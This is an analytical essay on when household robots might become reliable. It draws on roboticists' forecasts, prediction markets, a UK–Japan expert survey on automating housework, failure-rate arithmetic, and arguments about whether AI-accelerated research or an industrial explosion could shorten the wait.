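Musk has suggested that Optimus could cost as little as $20,000, and TechSpot reports that he thinks Tesla could be making a million a year by 2030. Metaculus users gave Tesla an 18% chance of being able to mass-produce humanoids by the end of 2027. 1X has promised to make its first customer deliveries in 2026, and Figure has begun testing its robots in rented homes. Understanding AI expects the home deployments announced for the end of 2026 to be quite limited, with some relying heavily on teleoperation.

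*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) mentions a humanoid company's chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of US households by 2030, which would be about 13 million robots. Companies sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids worldwide in 2025, so sales would have to more than quadruple every year, even if every robot went to an American home. If sales grew by 38% a year, as launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket did, humanoid makers would sell only about 100,000 robots from 2026 to 2030. On Metaculus, just 23 people forecast in *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) that companies would sell 3.5 million for domestic tasks before 2031, which would require sales to more than triple every year.

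Some robot makers doubt that household robots will arrive soon. In a Harper's article excerpted by Longreads, Marc Theermann, chief strategy officer of Boston Dynamics, isn't sure that the company believes in humanoids in the home "in the foreseeable future". Pras Velagapudi of Agility Robotics told the Wall Street Journal in late 2025 that a robot butler remained out of reach. In August 2026, Fortune reported that the head of the Chinese humanoid maker Unitree thought robots were still years from a "ChatGPT moment". Boston Dynamics and Agility build robots mainly for factories and warehouses, so they lose little by doubting the home market, but they also know what it takes to keep a humanoid working.

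### What Levine means by running a household

Levine first told Patel that it would take a single-digit number of years and, when pressed, settled on five as "a good median". His estimate was for a robot that the owner would tell once that dinner is at six, that laundry should be ready on Saturday and that it should ask every Monday what to buy. The robot would then keep working for six months or a year.

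Current models are far from this. Understanding AI reports that Physical Intelligence's latest model could retain at most 15 minutes of what it had done, and only by compressing its observations into text. Theophile Gervet, president of the start-up Genesis AI, thinks robot companies should concentrate on tasks of five to ten minutes and leave long-term planning to general AI companies. This division is difficult because people often change their plans when they notice something during a small task.

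Levine focuses less on when the household robot will be finished than on when the "flywheel" will start. This is his name for the loop in which working robots collect the data that improves them. He hoped it would start within a year or two, and it has arguably begun in businesses. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) describes customers who train the company's models on their own data, including one whose wheel loader, with nobody inside, fills dump trucks in Utah. In May 2026 Levine told Heater (2026), in *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*, that robotics had reached an inflection point and that its next phase would depend on collecting the right data from real use.

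### What counts as a household robot?

Forecasting platforms have to write down what would settle a question. The most detailed rules are those of *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, a market that Matthew Barnett opened on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. For the market to resolve "yes", a robot must do the following before 2030:

- Complete at least five kinds of chore from a list of six: cleaning, laundry, dishes, cooking, plant care and pet care.
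- Fail in no more than 5% of attempts, where a failure is anything a person has to fix.
- Take no more than five times as long as a person, with results at least as good as most people's.
- Work in a variety of homes, including ones with several levels, and learn the household's routines.

Independent reviews or case studies must confirm all this. The rules set no maximum price, so a million-dollar machine could count.

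Traders gave this a 49% chance in December 2025. Metaculus users gave lower odds to a robot of nearly the same description, with a 25% chance before late April 2029 and a 50% chance before August 2032, which implies about 30% by the start of 2030. Both forecasts predate Figure's 30-home test. Speed should be one of the easier conditions, since Epoch AI puts today's robots at three to ten times slower than people. Barnett's failure limit is much harder to meet, and Figure's robots failed almost nine times as often as it allows.

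The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and skilled forecasters, but it is less help with dates for housework. It asked its panel to choose between scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Even in the slow scenario, household robots can make coffee and unload a dishwasher. The Effective Altruism Forum post objects that this is faster than Jonas expects, although he is one of Wall Street's optimists. Panellists who expected even slower progress had no scenario to choose, so the answers may make the panel look more optimistic than it is. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, covered AI's effect on society, the arrival of human-level AI and the length of tasks that AI can complete, but none of these gives a date for a robot that can do housework.

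### The 65 experts

*The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed forecast of housework itself. It forecasts the share of time AI could save people on 17 household tasks, whether or not a robot does the work.

The University of Oxford's *40% of time spent on mundane chores could be automated* reports on a survey of 65 people, 29 from the UK and 36 from Japan. They were among 285 people identified in the two countries who worked on AI and related technologies, or on their business and social effects. The survey ran from September 2020 to June 2021 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and can then revise their own.

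Interviews with ten of the experts helped settle the list of tasks. Each expert then estimated what percentage of the time spent on each task "can be automated" in five years and in ten. Those with the highest and lowest estimates explained them in writing. After reading the explanations, 57 of the 65 experts changed at least some answers, and the average standard deviation of the ten-year estimates fell from 28 percentage points to 24.

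On average, the experts thought AI could save 27% of the time within five years and 39% within ten. The ten-year average was 44% for housework and 28% for care. The table gives some of the individual tasks.

| Task | Time saved within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 45% | 59% |
| Household cleaning | 34% | 46% |
| Dish washing | 33% | 47% |
| Cooking | 32% | 46% |
| Laundry | 29% | 43% |
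| Teaching a child | 27% | 40% |
| Caring for an adult | 24% | 35% |
| Physical childcare | 12% | 21% |

Averaged over all tasks, the experts' forecasts of the share of time AI would save within ten years ranged from 9% to 72%. Experts in the UK averaged 42% and those in Japan 36%. British men were the most optimistic group at 46%, compared with 38% for British women. In Japan, women were slightly more optimistic than men, at 38% compared with 35%.

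Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that male Japanese experts may do almost no housework. In a 2016 survey, only 52% of Japanese men aged 20 to 59 reported doing any, compared with 88% in the UK. The male experts justified their low estimates partly by expecting little demand at a high price, but one Japanese woman pointed out that people already pay a lot for good vacuum cleaners and rice cookers. Nobuko Nagase, one of the researchers, worries that the men's low expectations could lead Japan to neglect research on household automation.

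Estimates also varied by profession. Experts in corporate research and start-ups, who turn such technology into products, averaged 35%, compared with 40% for academics and 42% for people on the business side. The groups were small and not randomly sampled, so these differences are weak evidence about AI experts in general.

The estimates for care also reflect more than technical feasibility. The survey asked experts to consider only what was technically possible, but most of the explanations for low estimates concerned privacy, child development and whether society would accept machines as carers.

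The five-year forecasts reached their target dates between September 2025 and June 2026, and for physical chores they were too high. They imply that AI could now save about 24 of the 73 minutes that the average American spends each day on cooking, cleaning, laundry and kitchen clean-up. Robot vacuums and mops can save some cleaning time, but no product on general sale cooks, does the laundry and clears up the kitchen without an operator. The forecasts for shopping look more accurate, because software can do much of that work.

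The experts also got part of the order wrong. They expected AI to save a larger share of the time spent washing dishes than of the time spent teaching a child. Chatbots that can explain schoolwork arrived less than two years after the survey, while robots that wash dishes were still rare in late 2026. The ten-year forecasts are for 2030 and 2031, around Levine's date. For the dishwashing forecast to be right, robots would have to go within about four years from occasional demonstrations to saving nearly half the time spent on dishes.

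### The case for a few years

The best argument for an early date is that robots have recently improved a lot when given more data, as in Figure's jump from 8% to 56% in unfamiliar homes. They also need fewer examples of each new task. In 2025, Physical Intelligence's robot needed 176 examples to learn to turn a sock inside out. In August 2026, Generalist announced a model that could complete a new task after a single human demonstration, and Skild soon announced one that could complete new tasks of up to ten minutes after watching one video. If this works in ordinary homes, a family could teach a robot where the plates go by showing it once. Investors are also funding more attempts, and put roughly $5 billion into humanoid start-ups in 2025.

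Responding to the comparison with self-driving cars, Levine says their developers started with much worse technology. In 2009, when Google began its project, a team could engineer a good demonstration, but the software that recognised objects failed when the surroundings changed. General models now recognise far more and can also guess at consequences, such as what might happen on a floor with a "slippery" sign. Household mistakes are also easier to recover from. Parents let a child wash dishes unsupervised, but not learn to drive that way. A robot that drops a T-shirt can pick it up, finish the job and learn from the mistake.

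Patel objected that millions of people already use language models, yet this has not produced an obvious flywheel. Levine replied that one was close to working, and that physical mistakes are easier to notice than a wrong answer to a question. That is certainly true for people, but robots are worse at noticing them, so people may have to supply much of the correction at first, as Levine expects.

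### The case for ten years or more

Brooks wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a technology go from a laboratory demonstration to a deployed robot in less than ten years. Engineers first have to find out how well a method works, and then make it unlikely to fail when nobody is there to help. For robots that run on vision-language-action models, counting ten years from RT-2 in 2023 gives 2033, and counting from Figure's test in homes gives 2036. The ten-year rule is based on one roboticist's experience, and the date it gives depends heavily on which demonstration counts as the first.

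In August 2026, Brooks also offered an explanation for why progress feels so fast. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* argues that once an idea works in the laboratory, a gold rush follows, with major improvements every six months or so, but deployment doesn't speed up to match. When a reader suggested that AI might be shortening these cycles, Brooks called it the "this time is different" mistake. He dismissed the suggestion too quickly. People have often been wrong to think their own time was special, but this doesn't show that the speed never changes, and the growth in Falcon 9 launches had surprised Brooks himself.

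The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins see a real breakthrough in robot learning, but they compare it to self-driving cars in 2015. Waymo opened its first public driverless service five years later and reached its eleventh city six years after that. If household robots followed the same schedule, they would work unattended in some homes by 2031 and in many kinds of home around 2037, which would roughly fit both Levine's and Brooks's forecasts.

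Sceptics also question whether the new skills transfer to new situations. Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, considers changes of background basically solved, at least for his company, but not cases where a robot has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip and then meets one with buckles. In a Chinese pharmacy warehouse that Understanding AI visited in May 2026, Galbot had to train its robot on every new item, although each took only five minutes. According to *Media Monitor*, Jonathan Hurst of Agility called the premise that more data will solve robotics fundamentally flawed. Yann LeCun said in January that no humanoid company knew how to make its robots smart enough to be useful. Figure's results are fair evidence against the strongest version of Hurst's claim, since data did help, but they cover only three chores. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 nearly succeeded at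 loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had not learned, but did not manage it.

Cost could delay home use even if the robots work. Ani Kelkar of the consulting firm McKinsey estimates that only about $20 of every $100 that companies spend on deploying robots pays for the machine, and most of the rest pays for safety systems. A family cannot fence off its kitchen, so a home robot must be safe by itself. One trader on Manifold argued that a robot able to do housework would earn more in a restaurant or a shopping centre, where it could work all day. Companies would then send robots to businesses first. This could help Levine's flywheel, but the robots would be learning in restaurants instead of homes.

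### If failures halve every year

The disagreement over dates is largely a disagreement about how fast failures will become rarer. Start from the 44% failure rate in Figure's September test. If the rate halves every T months, the time t needed to reach a lower rate r is

t = T × log₂(44% ÷ r)

Getting from 44% to 1% takes about 5.5 halvings, and getting to 0.1% takes about 8.8. The table gives the dates for three halving times and the number of failures in a household that gives its robot 21 chores a week.

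| Failure rate | Failures in the household | Halving every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | One a week | Spring 2028 | Late 2029 | Late 2032 |
| 1% | One every five weeks | Mid-2029 | Early 2032 | Summer 2037 |
| 0.1% | One a year | Early 2031 | Mid-2035 | Spring 2044 |

The rate would have to halve about every nine months to reach 1% by September 2030, five years after Levine's interview. If it halved every year instead, robots would reach Barnett's 5% limit only weeks before his market closes, and that would cover just Figure's three chores.

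Nobody knows the real halving time, or whether it is steady. Figure's 8% and 56% come from two versions of its policies in one test, so they show the effect of data, not the speed of progress. Failures also have different causes. More training may quickly fix poor folding but do nothing about a bed too close to the wall for the robot to get round. If such cases made up 2 points of the 44% failure rate, the rate would never fall below 2% without a change to the robot's body.

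Each halving of the failure rate may also take more data than the last. If each one took four times as much, cutting failures from 44% to 1% would take 44², or about 1,900, times as much data. Figure, which had 16 million videos by late August at about 94 cents each, would need about 30 billion videos, costing nearly $29 billion. Better algorithms would reduce that cost, and AI that does research might find them sooner.

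A company must then show that the robot is as reliable as it seems. If a robot makes n attempts without failing, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, spread over many homes.

Accident rates take much longer to measure, and a chore can count as finished even if the robot caused an accident. In Harper's, James Vincent imagines a robot that pours boiling water into a baby's cup instead of a mug, or starts the washing machine with a cat inside. To show that a robot injures someone less than once in a million chores, a company would need about three million chores without an injury. That would take 2.7 years with a thousand robots doing 21 chores a week each, and 27 years with the 100 robots that GigaAI planned to lend out.

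A company that replaces its model every few months may have to repeat some of these tests each time. Developers can speed up software tests by running them on more computers, but only long use reveals faults like the cable problem in Agility's robots. Companies can save some of this time by letting robots work in homes under supervision while they improve, as Tau Robotics does.

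## Could AI that does research shorten the wait?

If household robots' failures halved every year, Figure's robots would reach a 1% failure rate on their three chores in early 2032. AI that did robotics research might make failures halve faster. Some researchers expect a much bigger effect, with AI's physical skill quickly catching up with its intellectual skill once it can do research.

### From research to an industrial explosion

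Their argument has four steps:

1. AI learns to do AI research, so AI models improve faster.
2. Those models design better robot policies, simulators, hands and factories.
3. Robots become good enough to build factories and more robots.
4. The new robots build still more, and production grows exponentially.

Supporters call the last two steps an industrial explosion. The most detailed estimate of its speed is in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* by Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He argues that such an AI could also operate robots, because some remote jobs, such as animation and mechanical engineering, already demand real-time control and physical prediction. He doesn't think hardware is the obstacle either, because people have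 done skilled work through remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s.

This starting point is further off than AI that can do research. Today's general models can prove famous theorems but can hardly load a simulated dishwasher. Binder doesn't consider them close to AGI, so their failures don't refute his argument. But controlling a body could be one of the last skills AI acquires, and the explosion he describes can't begin without it.

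Binder calculates the growth rate from US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have no workers. If robots did the work, the economy could put far more of its output into new factories and robots. Binder finds that production could then double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. He assumes no new technology. Robots and chips make up so little of total output that even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly slow the growth. He told Forethought, a research group, that the doubling time would be roughly a year even under heavy regulation.

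In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for a faster version, with production doubling every week. They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs machines that copy themselves, and finally builds things atom by atom.

In the scenario that Scott Alexander discusses in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, superintelligent AI converts existing factories to build robots, and they make a million a month by the end of 2028. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's successor to that scenario, recommends a course of action instead of predicting one. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, but the United States and China delay it to 2040 and limit robot production to fourfold growth a year.

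According to Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), humanoid production also grew fourfold a year between 2022 and 2025. They estimate that companies made 16,000 humanoids in 2025, mostly for research and marketing, and doubt that the trend will last. If it did, companies would make about a million in 2028, a twelfth of the rate in the earlier scenario, which counts robots of every kind.

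### Factories before families

An industrial explosion wouldn't need household robots. Binder's machine economy consists mainly of factory arms, excavators, cranes and mobile machines, and he thinks its growth rate doesn't depend on whether AI can replace babysitters. It would give households a large supply of cheap robots, but only after a delay. Binder expects investors to bid up the price of machinery at first, and total production to take several years to double.

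Factories could also pay more for the first good robots. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock, replacing labor that costs $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks. In a home where it replaced three hours of paid work a day, the same robot would take 11 months. If it worked at a quarter of a person's speed for those three hours, it would take more than three and a half years.

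### Half the work, ten times faster

Suppose that a reliable household robot is ten years away, and that half of the time is research that AI could do ten times faster. The research would shrink from five years to six months. The other five years would stay the same, so the wait would be 5.5 years and the whole project would go only about 1.8 times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor k, the speed-up of the whole is

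S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

The table shows how long a ten-year wait would become.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 years | 5.5 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 6 years | 2.8 years | 2 years |
| 95% | 5.3 years | 1.5 years | 6 months |

The formula is for steps that happen one after another, but companies can overlap some of them, for example by building a factory while they train the model. Overlap shortens the wait, but it can also make faster research less useful. If research and factory building each took five years and ran side by side, instant research would save no time.

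Binder uses similar arithmetic to reach an optimistic conclusion. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because everyone else could move to that task. This works for tasks that more workers can speed up, but a one-year durability test would still take a year.

### What intelligence can and cannot hurry

Software is the easiest part to speed up. Allshire and colleagues trained six model designs on the same data and got very different success rates, so an AI that searched for better designs could improve robots a lot without new recordings. It could also write simulations of kitchens and laundry rooms, but someone would still have to measure real cloth to make the simulated cloth behave like it.

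Physical trials take as long as the movement takes. 1X tested NEO's wrists for more than two million cycles. At one cycle a second without a break, that would take 23 days, and a redesigned wrist would need the test again. More robots can run more trials at once. A better AI could also learn more from each trial, which may be the most important way intelligence could shorten physical testing.

Recordings from real homes depend on families who agree to have a robot in the house. Better algorithms might need fewer hours of recordings, but a company still has to test its robot in unfamiliar homes to find out how well it works there.

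Factories take six to nine months to build in China with no limit on spending, and two years or more in most Western countries, according to Denain and Rivière. In their scenario, robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. Three years later, companies could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million is plausible if suppliers of precision gears expand quickly. Putting one in a tenth of American homes would take about 13 million. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and they leave out robots that build robots, which would matter more after the first few waves of production. Even during the Second World War, the United States needed four years to build up synthetic rubber production from almost nothing.

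Costs also tend to fall as manufacturers make more units. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimates that today's humanoids cost about $100,000 each, with perhaps 10,000 made a year, and assumes that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%. Ten doublings would bring output to about 10 million a year and the cost to about $11,000 each. A clever design could cut the cost sooner, but some of the saving comes from experience making millions of robots.

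Safety tests are harder to speed up, because serious accidents are so rare that even a thousand robots would need years of injury-free work to show that they are safe. Accurate simulation could replace some of this testing if certifiers accepted it.

Trust and ordinary business problems can delay even a robot that works. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, Timothy Lee recalls visiting a university where small wheeled robots from the company Starship delivered lunch. He thought they would soon be everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger but the robots were still not everywhere, though Lee knows of no technological breakthrough they lacked. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with human abilities to 100 million or more affordable, repairable robots.

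Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, thinks humanoids' "brains" hold them back more than their bodies do. If so, better AI could make existing machines much more useful. Cotra and Lee were discussing when AI could keep itself going without any people. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median is 50 years. Both would watch how quickly robots improve and how many of them companies make, and Lee would pay particular attention to how often they need repair.

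### Is AI already speeding up research?

The strongest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) summarises the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

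Several commentators expect the acceleration to continue. Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no clear bottleneck. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI building its own successors. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

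None of this evidence concerns robots. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which a computer can often score immediately, whereas researchers have to test a new robot policy on physical objects. If robotics research made up half of a ten-year wait, doubling its speed would cut the wait to seven and a half years.

### A skill from one video

The most direct evidence from robotics is *ATLAS* (2026), by Ren, Yao and colleagues, which is unrelated to Boston Dynamics' robot of the same name. They gave a Unitree G1 humanoid new skills from one video of a person and a written instruction for each task, without recording robot demonstrations or training a new VLA.

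Software first converts the person's movements into movements for the robot. Claude Opus 5.5 then divides them into steps, marks the moments of contact, names the object to look for and describes what success looks like. The robot finds the object with its depth camera, and the software moves the recorded reach to fit:

n = c + α · (p − q)

Here c is the hand's position in the converted recording, q is the point where the recorded hand touched its object, p is the position of the new object, and α rises from 0 to 1 during the reach. If the person in the video picked up a banana 40 centimetres ahead and the robot's paper ball lies 50 centimetres ahead, the robot's hand ends up 10 centimetres further forward than in the recording. A general balance controller then carries out the movement.

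The G1's hand still tended to stop several centimetres from its target, so a small network was trained on the robot's own attempts to correct the aim. This raised success at picking three objects off the floor from 15 of 60 attempts to 38 of 60. Between attempts, Claude also looked at the camera images and rewrote its instructions. After Claude revised the success check, the check counted an empty hand as a successful grasp 14% of the time, down from 42%, but it also missed 45% of real successes, up from 29%.

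On three simulated tasks in which a humanoid picks up a box, ATLAS succeeded 29, 28 and 30 times out of 30, within one success of the best policies trained on 100 robot demonstrations per task. Ren and colleagues point out that lifting a box tolerates errors of centimetres.

ATLAS also shows that much of the time goes to physical practice. Claude needed about a minute of computing to set up a task, but the robot then made five practice attempts at each step and had to relearn its corrections in every new session. A skill taught at floor level worked for an apple up to about 20 centimetres off the ground, but never at 40 centimetres. The system isn't yet precise enough for fine manipulation, which household robots need most.

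But people designed the method, and Claude only applied it to each new task. Other projects give AI more of the engineer's work. In HuGo, which Ren and colleagues cite, a language model writes the robot's control program, improves it in simulation and refines it after trials on the real robot. For HITCH, Claude wrote the programs that generated the training examples. These projects support the second step of the argument, that AI can help design better robot software, but they don't show how much sooner a home robot would arrive.

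### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a speed that depends more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They use the term technological determinism for the belief that superintelligence will overcome these limits. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, describes their example from medicine, where AI may find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues would redesign the trials so that patients benefit sooner. Regulators could similarly change how they test care robots, for instance by deciding in advance which simulated tests they would accept.

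Brooks makes a similar point about business. He thinks people wrongly assume that supply chains and customer support will "just happen" once a technology works. Care homes have their own obstacles, such as the time staff lose wheeling a lifting device between rooms. A robot that drove itself to the bedside would save that time, so better technology can overcome some organisational problems too.

Binder replies that slow adoption can delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it. He argues that a few more years hardly matter when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He expects AI workers to spread like newly arrived skilled labourers, faster than cars or trains did, and notes that people adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. He also argues that if one American state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighbouring state, and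 that a country that refused them would fall behind its rivals.

This reply is much stronger for factories than for homes. A few years matter little to a forecast of world production, but they matter a great deal to an 85-year-old who needs help getting out of bed. Competition also works differently for homes. A company can move its factory to a state that allows robots and ship the goods back, but a care robot has to satisfy the rules where the old person lives, and the family has to be willing to let it in.
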